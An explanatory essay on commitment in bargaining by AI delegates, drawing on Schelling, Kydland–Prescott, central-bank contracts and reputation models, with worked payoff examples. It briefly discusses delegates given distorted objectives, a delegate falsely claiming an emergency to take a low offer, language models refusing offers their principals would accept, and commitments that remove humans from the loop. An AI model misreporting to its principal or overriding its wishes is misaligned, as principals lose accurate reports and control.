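# Whether faithful AI delegates abandon commitments: renegotiation and the temptation to back down

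## What is a faithful AI delegate, and why would its principal want it committed?

A faithful AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates or acts for a person or organisation, its principal, and ranks the possible outcomes as the principal does. Economists have argued since the 1950s that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to change course. If a seller can see that a buyer cannot go above a certain price, the buyer may well get the house at that price. A faithful delegate seems to lack this advantage. It does whatever is best for its principal at the moment of choosing, so it will drop a threat or promise once keeping it would leave the principal worse off. An opponent who foresees this has no reason to take the threat or promise seriously.

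The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The agent is the *delegate*, and the *counterparty* is the other side, whose behaviour the principal hopes to influence. Such arrangements are already in use. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training language models to protect the people they act for, mentions agents that bargain with vendors, manage a firm's communications and recommend investments. In that paper, loyalty means control over information. For example, if a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, a candid answer may help the seller and weaken the buyer. Faithfulness concerns the delegate's choices, and a delegate that guards every secret could still back down at the wrong moment.

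The closest idea in AI safety to a faithful delegate is intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives, not ability, so an assistant who buys apples for H in the mistaken belief that H likes them is still aligned. A faithful delegate is an idealised assistant that makes no such mistakes. It ranks outcomes as its principal does and, unless told otherwise, picks the best available action at each moment. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is even less clear than "trying". This hardly matters on most errands, but it matters in bargaining because a principal can want one thing before the counterparty has moved and something else afterwards.

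*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that aligning AI agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Two perfectly faithful delegates can therefore bargain over a price as hard as their principals would, and each principal will look for an advantage.

### The power to bind oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of one such advantage. Suppose both sides would prefer any of a range of prices to no deal. Each would sooner give way than lose the deal, and each knows this of the other, so no price in the range is a natural stopping point. Schelling argues that a bargainer can settle the matter by voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some freedom of choice: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

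In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, so $16,000 is now their limit. The buyer gains by making some of their own choices worse, because the seller must accept $16,000 or keep the house.

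The bet works only if the buyer cannot revoke it, the seller can see it, and the buyer makes it before the seller commits. A seller who has already bound himself to $19,000 gets that price. If each side binds itself without knowing that the other has done so, there is no sale.

The buyer in this story has made a *commitment*. Hammond and colleagues define the term much as Schelling uses it. An actor commits by binding itself to a course of action so that it either cannot back out or would lose something by doing so. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through.

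Threats and promises are the two uses of commitment that matter most here. Some threats need no commitment. A country that would want to fight back if attacked, and announces that it will, is only reporting its own incentives. Other threats are harder to make credible because, in Schelling's analysis, the threatener has no incentive to carry them out "either before the event or after". An example is a threat to hold a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener benefits only if the other side believes the threat, and loses by carrying it out.

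A promise is owed to the other party, whereas a threat must be one that the person threatened cannot call off. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of corporations, and it is a privilege because few people would lend to a company they could not sue. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to let his victim go, and would do so if the victim could guarantee silence. Both want the victim to make that promise, but neither can find a way to make it binding.

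### The four-unit bargain

A small game shows what commitment is worth. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) uses it to introduce a study of contracts with third parties, and it is slightly reworded here to fit an AI delegate. A counterparty and the delegate's principal have four units to divide. The counterparty moves first and offers either a low split, with 3 for itself and 1 for the principal, or a high split, with 1 for itself and 3 for the principal. The delegate sees the offer and accepts or refuses it. If it refuses, both sides get 0, and there is no second round.

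We can solve such a game by starting at the end. A faithful delegate accepts either split, because rejecting gives its principal 0, while accepting gives the principal 3 under the high split and 1 under the low split. The counterparty can work this out beforehand, so it offers the low split, which leaves it with 3 and the principal with 1.

The delegate could in principle follow any of four plans, and the counterparty's best offer depends on which of them it expects.

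| Delegate's plan | Counterparty's best offer | Counterparty gets | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either split | Low | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse low, accept high | High | 1 | 3 |
| Accept low, refuse high | Low | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse either split | Makes no difference | 0 | 0 |

The principal does best under the second plan. If the counterparty believes the delegate will refuse the low split, it offers the high one. The principal then gets 3 instead of 1, so the ability to commit is worth 2 units to the principal.

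Together with the high offer, the second plan is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. The delegate loses nothing by planning to refuse a low offer that never comes. Solving the game backwards misses this outcome because it finds only *subgame-perfect equilibria*, the stricter standard that game theorists usually apply when players move in turn. Under this standard, every player's plan must be the best choice at every point the game could reach, including points that actual play never reaches. Only the first plan qualifies, because a delegate that did receive the low split would do better to take it. Gerratana and Koçkesen remark that the responder would commit to the second plan if she could do so credibly.

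The same conflict appears over time. Before the counterparty moves (*ex ante*), the principal prefers a delegate that refuses low splits, because 3 is more than 1. After a low split arrives (*ex post*), the principal prefers a delegate that accepts it, because 1 is more than 0. The principal's taste for units hasn't changed. Economists call this time inconsistency.

A commitment can work even if the counterparty is not certain that the delegate will keep it. Suppose the counterparty thinks the delegate will refuse a low offer with probability *p*. A low offer then earns the counterparty 3(1 − *p*) on average, while a high offer earns it 1 for sure, so it prefers the high offer when *p* is above two thirds. If the counterparty knows that the delegate is faithful and uncommitted, it puts *p* at zero.

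A delegate that will refuse the low split whatever happens gets its principal 3 if the counterparty gives way and 0 if it does not. If the counterparty gives way with probability *q*, the principal gets 3*q* on average, compared with a certain 1 without the commitment. The principal therefore does better on average with the commitment when *q* is above one third.

These calculations assume that the units measure everything the principal cares about, which is often false of people. In laboratory versions of the game, where one person proposes a division and another accepts or refuses, responders very often turn down offers of a fifth or less. Someone who would rather have nothing than accept an insulting share does not get a payoff of 1 from the low split. A faithful delegate for that person would refuse it without needing a commitment. The difficult case is a principal who, once offered the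 low split, would rather take the 1 than get nothing.

People seem to use the power to commit when they have it, but they demand less than pure self-interest would predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students bargain over 12 euros. In some sessions the responder could first bind herself, with the proposer's knowledge, to refuse anything below an amount she chose. If bargaining failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10, but nobody did. Responders who could commit demanded about 6.4 euros on average, which is close to an equal split but well above the minimum that responders set when they could not bind themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the pattern best. The figure of 2 units therefore applies to players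 who care only about their own share, and commitment is probably worth less between people.

### Faithful and distorted delegates

Schelling described two ways that sending an agent can supply the missing commitment. The principal may give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see that they are. A purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in a strong position to refuse to pay more. The principal may also use an agent that has its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

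With an AI delegate, the second method could be a matter of configuration. The principal gives the delegate a *distorted objective*, a goal that differs from the principal's own and is chosen for its effect on the counterparty. Suppose this objective scores accepting the low split at −1 and refusing at 0. The delegate then refuses the low split but still accepts the high one. A counterparty that knows this offers the high split, and the principal collects 3. Because refusing is the delegate's best choice even after a low offer has arrived, it has no reason to back down, and the threat satisfies subgame perfection.

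Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyze cases of this kind for software that learns to play a market game on its user's behalf. In one, a firm gains by misleading an agent that works entirely in its interest. Two firms each choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent settles on producing 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, that agent raises production to 1/4, the rival's agent responds by cutting back to 1/8, and the first firm's profit, calculated at its true cost, rises to 1/32.

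*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that, if the other agents' play is held fixed, the most a principal can gain by misdescribing its wishes to its own agent equals the amount by which the agent falls short of the best action it could have reached. A loyal agent doesn't fall short, so its principal gains nothing by misdescribing its wishes. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the whole value of a distorted objective comes from the counterparty's reaction. In the four-unit bargain, no false description can improve on accepting a fixed low offer, but one can be worth 2 units if the offer depends on what the counterparty expects the delegate to do.

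Distortion can also hurt the principal, however. When both firms in the production example mislead their agents, each declares a cost of 2/5 and earns 1/50, less than when both were honest. In the four-unit bargain, a delegate that hates low offers will reject the 1 unit it could have had if the counterparty makes a low offer anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the delegate. More generally, this delegate is no longer trying to do what the principal wants. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments made through AI agents may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to take humans out of the loop. Their example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

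*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a gentler distortion for a delegate that someone may threaten. The principal gives the delegate an extra goal of preventing some substitute act, which the delegate cares about as much as preventing the harm the principal fears, in the hope that a threatener will target the substitute instead. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this does not leave the threatener worse off. However, the principal does not share the extra goal, and the approach works only if the threatener believes that the delegate has it.

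A delegate without any such distortion may do worse than no delegate. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran the offer-and-refusal game with human delegates. Responders got a smaller share when they sent a delegate whose incentives the proposer couldn't see, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of the experiment, delegation helped whichever side used it when the other side could see the delegate's incentives.

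So the principal in the four-unit bargain appears to have two options. It can send a delegate that shares its goals and gets 1 unit, or a delegate with different goals that gets 3. Schelling's first method, the fixed instruction, suggests a third option, in which a delegate that shares the principal's goals refuses the low split because the principal told it to. Whether this option is real depends on what a faithful delegate does if it is offered the low split anyway and the principal would now be better off accepting the 1 unit. It also depends on whether the principal and delegate can rewrite the instruction at that point.

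## Is a faithful delegate always tempted to back down once a threat has failed?

Suppose a principal has told its delegate to refuse the low split in the four-unit bargain. The counterparty knows this and offers the low split anyway, so the threat has failed. As Schelling (1980) writes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, it can no longer deter anyone, "and only the commitment exists to motivate fulfillment". The argument that a faithful delegate will now back down has four premises:

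1. Carrying out the threat would leave the principal worse off, at that moment, than dropping it.
2. The delegate knows this.
3. The delegate chooses by the principal's preferences as they stand at that moment.
4. Nothing that happens later depends on the choice.

If all four premises hold, the delegate takes the 1 unit, and a counterparty that foresees this will ignore the threat.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If the principal would rather have nothing than an insulting share, it loses nothing by refusing. If the delegate wrongly believes that the low split is worthless, it will refuse in good faith. If the delegate follows a distorted objective, or the preferences its principal had before the offer arrived, it may refuse while knowing what the principal loses. If the delegate has to bargain again, it may refuse now to get better offers later.

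Promises create the same temptation, but at a different point. Schelling notes that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds. The temptation to drop a threat therefore arises only after someone has defied it, but the temptation to break a promise arises whenever someone has relied on it.

### Time inconsistency

The standard account of time inconsistency comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which is about governments. One of its examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. But once houses are there, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees, even at some expense. People who foresee this build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. A government that announces it will never protect the plain is in the same position as a delegate that announces it will refuse a low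 split.

Their general argument needs only two periods. The public makes a decision *x* in the first period, and the government chooses a policy *g* in the second. The public's decision depends on what it expects the policy to be. Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if at each date it is the best choice available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that the government will choose in the same way later. By the second period, *x* is in the past, so a government that acts consistently considers only what *g* will do from then on. The plan that is best from the outset also takes account of a further term:

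(effect of *g* on *x*) × (effect of *x* on welfare)

The two plans are the same only if one of these effects is zero. In the four-unit bargain, *x* is the counterparty's offer and *g* is the delegate's plan for answering it. Neither effect is zero, because a plan to refuse low splits changes the offer, and the better offer is worth 2 units to the principal. A delegate that considers only the offer in front of it ignores its plan's effect on that offer.

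This problem arises even when the government is neither foolish nor selfish. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on a fixed objective and that the government knows what its policies will do. They also say that short-sightedness isn't the cause, since a consistent policymaker considers the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thinks the surprising part of the result was that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, since complaints about greedy rulers were nothing new. Similarly, a principal can't solve the problem by finding a more faithful delegate.

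### A worked example: inflation

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put numbers on the temptation. In a simple version of their model, a policymaker chooses inflation π to make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here πᵉ is the inflation the public expected, and *b* is a positive number. The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which can raise employment and also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that, with about $1 trillion of US public debt in 1981, each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. Their policymaker has the preferences of a typical member of the public, and is in that sense the public's faithful delegate.

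Suppose first that the policymaker cannot commit. The public has already formed its expectation, so πᵉ is fixed. At the margin, more inflation adds π to the loss and subtracts *b*, so the policymaker raises inflation until π = *b*. But the public can work this out in advance and expects exactly *b*. Nobody is surprised, so the second term is zero and the loss is *b*²/2.

Now suppose the policymaker can commit. The public will expect whatever inflation it announces, so the second term is zero and the best announcement is zero inflation, which gives a loss of zero. But once the public believes the announcement, the policymaker would do better by breaking it. With πᵉ = 0 it would again choose π = *b*, for a loss of ½*b*² − *b*² = −*b*²/2.

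| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss | Loss if *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker breaks a promise the public believes | 0 | *b* | −*b*²/2 | −2 |
| Policymaker keeps the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policymaker cannot commit | *b* | *b* | *b*²/2 | 2 |

Barro and Gordon define the *temptation* as the gain from breaking the rule while others expect the policymaker to keep it, which here is *b*²/2. In the four-unit bargain, the corresponding figure is the 1 unit lost by refusing.

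### Central bankers with different goals

A government can't escape this problem by handing the decision to a central banker who shares society's preferences. The banker minimises the same loss, faces the same fixed expectations and so chooses the same inflation, *b*.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Suppose the banker gives inflation 1 + *w* times the weight society gives it. Inflation then settles at *b*/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 1, inflation halves and society's loss falls from *b*²/2 to *b*²/8, so society gains from the banker's distorted objective.

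In a model this simple, the banker could never hate inflation too much. But Rogoff's model includes supply shocks, such as a sudden rise in costs. A banker who cares about almost nothing but inflation will let employment swing too widely after these shocks, so the ideal extra weight on inflation is large but finite.

Society will also sometimes regret appointing the banker. In a later essay, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes a Congress that complains that the banker sets interest rates too high. The complaint is sincere, because the public has already formed its expectations and Congress would now like more inflation. Congress still reappoints the banker, whose presence will keep next year's expectations low.

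Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, keeps a banker with ordinary preferences but ties the banker's reward to inflation. In the simple model, a banker who loses *t* for each point of inflation chooses π = *b* − *t*, so a penalty of *b* per point brings inflation to zero. Because the penalty per point is the same in good times and bad, the banker still responds to shocks as society would wish. Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, shows that an inflation target set below the level society wants can have the same effect in the basic case, where a banker who aims for inflation of −*b* ends up at zero.

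The equivalent contract in the four-unit bargain would fine the delegate more than 1 unit for accepting a low split. But the fine works only if the delegate cares about it. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, point out that a banker who took the job for its prestige has no reason to act on the contract's incentives. Similarly, a delegate that cares only about its principal's units would not care about a fine that leaves those units untouched. The principal would have to write the fine into the delegate's goals, which would give the delegate a distorted objective after all.

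Someone also has to collect the fine. McCallum (1995) argues in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency. The government would have to penalise the banker for inflation it welcomed. Likewise, the principal in the bargain would have to punish its delegate for securing a unit that the principal wanted. This objection seems strong wherever the principal can waive the fine, but it has less force where waiving it is slow. Rogoff similarly argues that central bank independence can help even if the legislature can later revoke it, provided that revoking it takes time.

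McCallum also disputes the premise about how a policymaker chooses. He thinks it is wrong to presume that a central bank that cannot bind itself must produce excess inflation. If he is right, an agent might keep to the better plan without any change in its goals, but that possibility needs a separate argument.

### If later offers depend on the choice

Most businesses bargain more than once. Suppose the delegate plays the four-unit bargain repeatedly, each time with a new counterparty that can see what it did before. Counterparties offer the high split until the delegate accepts a low one, and after that every counterparty offers low.

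Now a low split arrives, perhaps because someone wants to test the delegate. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit in the next round. If the delegate accepts, its principal gets 1 now and 1 in every later round. If the delegate refuses, its principal gets 0 now and 3 in every later round. A gain of 2 units in every later round is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so refusing is at least as good as accepting when

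2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

This condition is fairly easy to meet. A principal that values the next deal half as much as the present one would want its delegate to hold firm. The delegate can do so and still be perfectly faithful, because holding firm serves the principal best in this case.

The threshold depends on how long people remember. If accepting a low split spoils only the next offer, refusing gives up 1 to preserve 2δ, and the threshold discount factor rises to 1/2. Barro and Gordon study a similarly short memory in the inflation model, where the public distrusts the policymaker for one period after a broken promise. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains *b*²/2 and loses δ*b*²/2 from the distrust. The loss is always smaller than the gain, so the promise isn't credible. The lowest inflation the policymaker can credibly promise is *b*(1 − δ)/(1 + δ),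 or about a nineteenth of *b* with a discount factor of 0.9. If the public never forgave a broken promise, zero inflation would be credible at any discount factor of 1/2 or more.

Reputation is also less reliable than the threshold suggests. If counterparties always offer the low split and the delegate always accepts, nobody can gain by acting differently, however patient the principal is. More generally, a wide range of outcomes can be stable when a patient player meets a series of short-lived opponents and everyone knows its preferences (Manea, *Reputation*, lecture slides). The theory doesn't guarantee that the delegate will get the good outcome.

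The relationship must also last long enough. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) gives the example of a successful currency attack that topples the central bank, leaving it no future in which to use a reputation. A small firm could likewise run out of money while its delegate is still turning down low offers. Such risks lower δ, since a round that may never happen is worth less today.

Backing down is more tempting when everyone knows which round is the last. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain the problem with Reinhard Selten's story of a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, each in a different market. The store wants to frighten them off by fighting the first one to enter, but fighting costs more than giving way. In the last market there is nobody left to frighten, so the store gives way. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the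 second-to-last market would frighten nobody, and the store gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so the store never fights.

Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about the store's motives is enough to restore the threat. If rivals think the store might enjoy fighting, even a store that does not will fight early rivals, because giving way once would reveal the truth to the rest.

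The four-unit bargain is the same game in different units. Refusing a low split corresponds to fighting, and a counterparty in the final round offers the high split only if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 2/3. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a counterparty with *n* rounds left, counting its own, offers the high split if the chance that the delegate truly prefers refusing is above (2/3)ⁿ. If there are twenty rounds and this chance is 10 percent, the first fifteen counterparties offer the high split, and low offers begin only in the last five rounds.

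This mechanism works only if counterparties are uncertain about the delegate's goals. If every counterparty can verify that the delegate is faithful and that its principal cares only about units, the threat fails from the first round. So in a long but finite series, a principal may do better if outsiders are not quite sure whom its delegate serves.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result of this kind. If opponents see even a small chance that a long-lived player will always stick to its ideal commitment, that player, if patient enough, gets nearly everything the commitment would bring. Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying when players move in turn, because opponents may be unable to tell different plans apart. In the four-unit bargain, a delegate that has refused ten low splits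 might accept a high one or might refuse everything, and a counterparty that suspects it will refuse everything has no reason to improve its offer.

Even within a single dispute, carrying out a threat can sometimes protect the credibility of later ones. Schelling suggests breaking one large threat into a series of small ones. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid may not be believable, because ending it would hurt both sides. But if the donor makes a small cut for each small misuse of funds, the first few cuts show that more will follow.

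Finally, a principal could make its delegate more patient than itself. Rogoff suggests appointing a central banker with an exceptionally low discount rate, because such a banker has more to lose from a damaged reputation. A principal with a discount factor of 0.2 would take the low split, but a delegate with a factor of 0.5 would refuse it on the principal's behalf. This is still a distortion, though a mild one, because the two agree about the value of every deal and differ only about how long to wait.

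### If the principal cares about more than the deal

The premise that carrying out the threat hurts the principal can also be false. Suppose that, when the low split arrives, the principal values keeping its word at *v* units. Refusing is then worth *v* and accepting is worth 1, so the principal gains nothing by backing down if *v* is at least 1. The same calculation applies to a principal who enjoys punishing a greedy offer. Schelling lists a strong desire for revenge among the things that can make a threat believable, and remarks that this method is probably most available to people who really are vengeful.

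A principal who values keeping their word may still be tempted to back down when more is at stake. Someone who values their word at 5 units has no reason to break it for 1 unit but may well do so for 10. To avoid the temptation, the principal must also still value their word when the low split arrives. The original argument applies to someone who sincerely calls their word priceless on Monday but finds on Friday that they want the money.

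A delegate can also refuse out of a dislike of unfairness that its principal does not share. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that language models often reject low offers in games like this one unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. A model that refuses for this reason is unfaithful if its principal would have wanted the 1 unit, even though the principal may profit when counterparties expect the refusal.

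Ignorance can have a similar effect. A principal could tell its delegate, falsely, that it has no use for fewer than 2 units. The delegate would then refuse the low split while still trying to do what the principal wants. Schelling describes a similar trick, in which someone making a threat pretends to hold the mistaken belief that carrying it out would do them little harm. The trick may fail with a capable delegate, which might work out from its principal's other dealings that 1 unit is worth having. More often, a delegate is uncertain without having been deceived, for instance about whether circumstances have changed since the principal gave the instruction.

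### Threats that sometimes fail

The temptation to back down matters mainly because threats can fail for ordinary reasons. If commitments always worked, the counterparty would offer the high split every time and the delegate would never have to refuse. In Schelling's account, a threat can fail because the threatener misjudged what the other side wants or didn't make the threat clear, or because the other side had already committed itself or was unable to comply.

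Suppose a share *q* of counterparties gives way to a commitment they know about, and the rest offer the low split regardless. As before, the commitment is worth making when 3*q* is more than 1. If *q* is one half, the principal collects about 150 units with the commitment and 100 without it in 100 separate bargains.

But the delegate must refuse about fifty low splits to earn those 150 units, and each refusal gives up a unit the principal would like to have. If the delegate could secretly accept them, the total would be 200. A commitment can therefore be well worth making and still give the delegate a reason to back down in half of its negotiations.

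A reputation for refusing low splits is also less valuable if threats can fail. If later counterparties give way only with probability *q*, refusing a low split today preserves an average of 3*q* instead of 1 in each later round, so refusing is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/(3*q*). This threshold is 1/3 if everyone gives way and 2/3 if only half do. Once *q* falls to one third, no amount of patience is enough.

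Schelling worked out how a threatener can lose less when threats fail, by committing to carry them out with some probability instead of always. In the four-unit bargain, a delegate that refuses just over two thirds of low splits still deters a counterparty that responds to incentives, and its principal loses roughly a third fewer units to failed threats. The average payoff is about 3*q* + (1 − *q*)/3. With *q* at one half, this is 1.67 instead of 1.5, and the commitment is worth making whenever *q* is above one quarter.

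The calculation assumes that a threat of possible punishment fails no more often than a threat of certain punishment. Schelling calls this a somewhat special assumption, since some people will defy a two-in-three chance of punishment but not a certainty. With a partial threat, the delegate has to refuse less often, but whenever the lottery requires it to refuse, it is still tempted to accept because accepting would be better for its principal.

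### When the temptation exists

A faithful delegate is not always tempted to back down. In the four-unit bargain, it has reason to accept a low split exactly when the 1 unit on offer is worth more to the principal than the value the principal places on refusing plus the present value of the better offers that refusing would preserve. The delegate must also know this and choose by what the principal wants now. The 1 unit is worth more if the principal cares only about the units and will never again bargain with anyone who might hear of the outcome. It often isn't if the principal is patient, has a visible record and has many deals ahead.

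## How can a delegate tell a changed situation from a temptation?

A delegate that never drops a commitment will sometimes carry out one that no longer makes sense. Suppose a firm has told its delegate to refuse low splits in the four-unit bargain. A low split arrives, and the firm would now be better off with the 1 unit than with nothing. This can come about in at least three ways:

1. The counterparty has defied the threat. It knew about the commitment and made the low offer anyway.
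2. The commitment has lost its purpose. For example, a regulator has unexpectedly capped prices, so the high split is now illegal and no threat can produce one.
3. Refusing has become very expensive, for a reason the firm foresaw. It knew it might run short of cash, and this week it cannot pay its staff without a deal.

Only the defiance case is pure temptation, because the firm made the commitment with defiance in mind. But a delegate that considers only which action is best now will accept in all three cases.

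Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, draws similar lines for people who make resolutions. For Holton, a resolution is an intention meant to hold firm against desires the person expects to have later. Someone who resolves to work this evening and then gives in to those desires is weak-willed, but it isn't weak-willed to drop a resolution because its premise was false. Persisting is mere stubbornness if a person resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperate after one. Holton adds that believing the premise was false is no excuse if the person came to believe it only because they wanted to give in. A delegate that looks hard enough for reasons to take the 1 unit could likewise convince itself that its commitment rested on a false premise.

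The delegate would do better to ask what its principal would have wanted in this situation if the principal had considered it before the counterparty moved. In the case of defiance, the principal would have wanted it to refuse, since the plan to refuse produces high offers. Under the price cap, the principal would have wanted it to accept, because no plan of the delegate's could have changed the offer. For the cash shortage, the answer depends on how bad the shortage is and who knows about it.

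The counterparty may be able to create a case of lost purpose. Suppose its board has forbidden it to offer the high split. Refusing now looks as pointless as it does under the price cap, but a principal thinking ahead would still want the delegate to refuse. If the delegate excuses counterparties that have restricted their own options, as Schelling's house buyer does, every counterparty has a reason to do the same. The price cap is a good excuse partly because the counterparty did not cause it.

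### An urgent need for cash

Suppose the principal sometimes urgently needs a little cash, and any deal would meet the need. Let *s* be the extra value a deal has because of this need. Accepting the low split is then worth 1 + *s*, accepting the high split 3 + *s*, and refusing still 0. One negotiation in five is an emergency, where *s* is 9, and in the rest *s* is 0. As in the earlier example of threats that sometimes fail, half of all counterparties respond to what they expect the delegate to do, and the other half offer the low split regardless.

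The delegate could follow one of three rules. It could never accept a low split, always accept one, or accept one only when *s* is above some threshold, say 5. Suppose for now that the delegate really does follow its rule and that counterparties know the rule. The principal's average payoffs are:

| Delegate's rule | Counterparty can see *s* | Only the delegate can see *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Never yield | 2.4 | 2.4 |
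| Always yield | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Yield only if *s* is above 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Never yielding is the worst rule here because half of the emergencies end with no deal, losing 10 units each time. Always yielding avoids these losses but gives up the high offers. The threshold rule does better than either.

When the counterparty can see *s*, it knows exactly when the threat is off and offers the low split on those days. The principal gets 10 in an emergency and an average of 1.5 on an ordinary day, which comes to 3.2 overall. The exception therefore has a price, since some of these counterparties would have offered the high split to a delegate that never yields. If a share *q* of counterparties responds to threats, holding firm at a given *s* is worth *q*(3 + *s*) and yielding is worth 1 + *s*. Yielding is better only if

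*s* > (3*q* − 1)/(1 − *q*).

The right threshold is 1 when *q* is one half and 17 when *q* is nine tenths. At 17, even this emergency wouldn't justify an exception.

When only the delegate can see *s*, the threshold rule does slightly better. The counterparty doesn't know which days are emergencies, only that a low offer succeeds one time in five. A low offer is therefore worth 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 to it, less than the 1 unit it gets from a high offer, so counterparties that respond to threats offer the high split every day, including in emergencies.

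But this works only if emergencies are rare. The threat deters low offers only if the delegate refuses at least two thirds of them. If it yields more often, the threat also fails in ordinary negotiations. If two negotiations in five were emergencies, the threshold rule would bring the principal an average of 4.0 units, less than the 4.6 from always yielding. If the counterparty could see *s*, the same rule would bring an average of 4.9, because the threat would still work in the other three negotiations.

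The larger problem with a private excuse is that nobody can check it. On an ordinary day, a faithful delegate that receives a low offer does better for its principal by accepting it and claiming an emergency. If counterparties expect this, they all offer the low split, and the principal's average drops from 3.4 to 2.8, the same as with no threat. When real emergencies occur in one negotiation out of five, the threat fails if counterparties think the delegate also claims an emergency on more than one ordinary day in six. An honest delegate that misjudges its principal's finances that often would undermine the threat just as much.

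### How much discretion to leave

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem in a person who wants to save. The person can remove some of their future options before they learn how badly they need to spend, and they will later be tempted to spend too much. If an outsider could verify the need, a contract could tie spending to it and avoid all temptation. If only the person can observe the need, any option they keep for a real need is also available when they are merely tempted.

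In Amador and colleagues' model, when the time comes to choose, a person whose need is θ gives the future only a fraction β of the weight they would have given it beforehand. They therefore choose as their earlier self would have chosen with a need of θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and the greatest possible need is 1.5. Someone with a need of 1.3 will want to spend as if it were about 1.6, which is more than any real need could justify. Amador and colleagues conclude that everyone above a certain level of need should get the same allowance. For many distributions of need, the best rule is a minimum level of savings with free choice above it, and the minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

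For a delegate that haggles over many possible prices, the equivalent is a floor. The delegate may use its judgment above the floor but never goes below it. This gives it some room to respond to facts only it knows and limits what it can give away if its judgment is bad.

A floor of this kind can't work in the four-unit bargain, because the delegate can only accept or refuse. Accepting a low split is better for the principal at every value of *s*, so a delegate that judges for itself will always accept. Unless the principal can penalize yielding or have someone else check *s*, the principal must choose between a delegate that always yields and one that never does. With *q* at one half, never yielding is better only if *s* averages less than 1, and in the example it averages 1.8.

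A payment to a third party can restore the middle option. Suppose the principal must pay 2 units whenever its delegate accepts a low split. On an ordinary day, accepting is now worth 1 − 2 = −1, so a faithful delegate refuses. In an emergency, it is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the delegate accepts. The principal averages 3.2 units, even though nobody else can see *s*. As with Walsh's contracts, a fine on the delegate alone would not work. The money also shouldn't go to the counterparty, because a successful low offer would then bring it 5 units instead of 3. If one low offer in five succeeded, making one would be worth exactly as much as making a high offer, so the threat of refusal might no longer deter low offers.

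Economists call this sort of waste "money burning". In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two results in the original paper by showing that the best contract can include money burning, even with only two possible levels of need.

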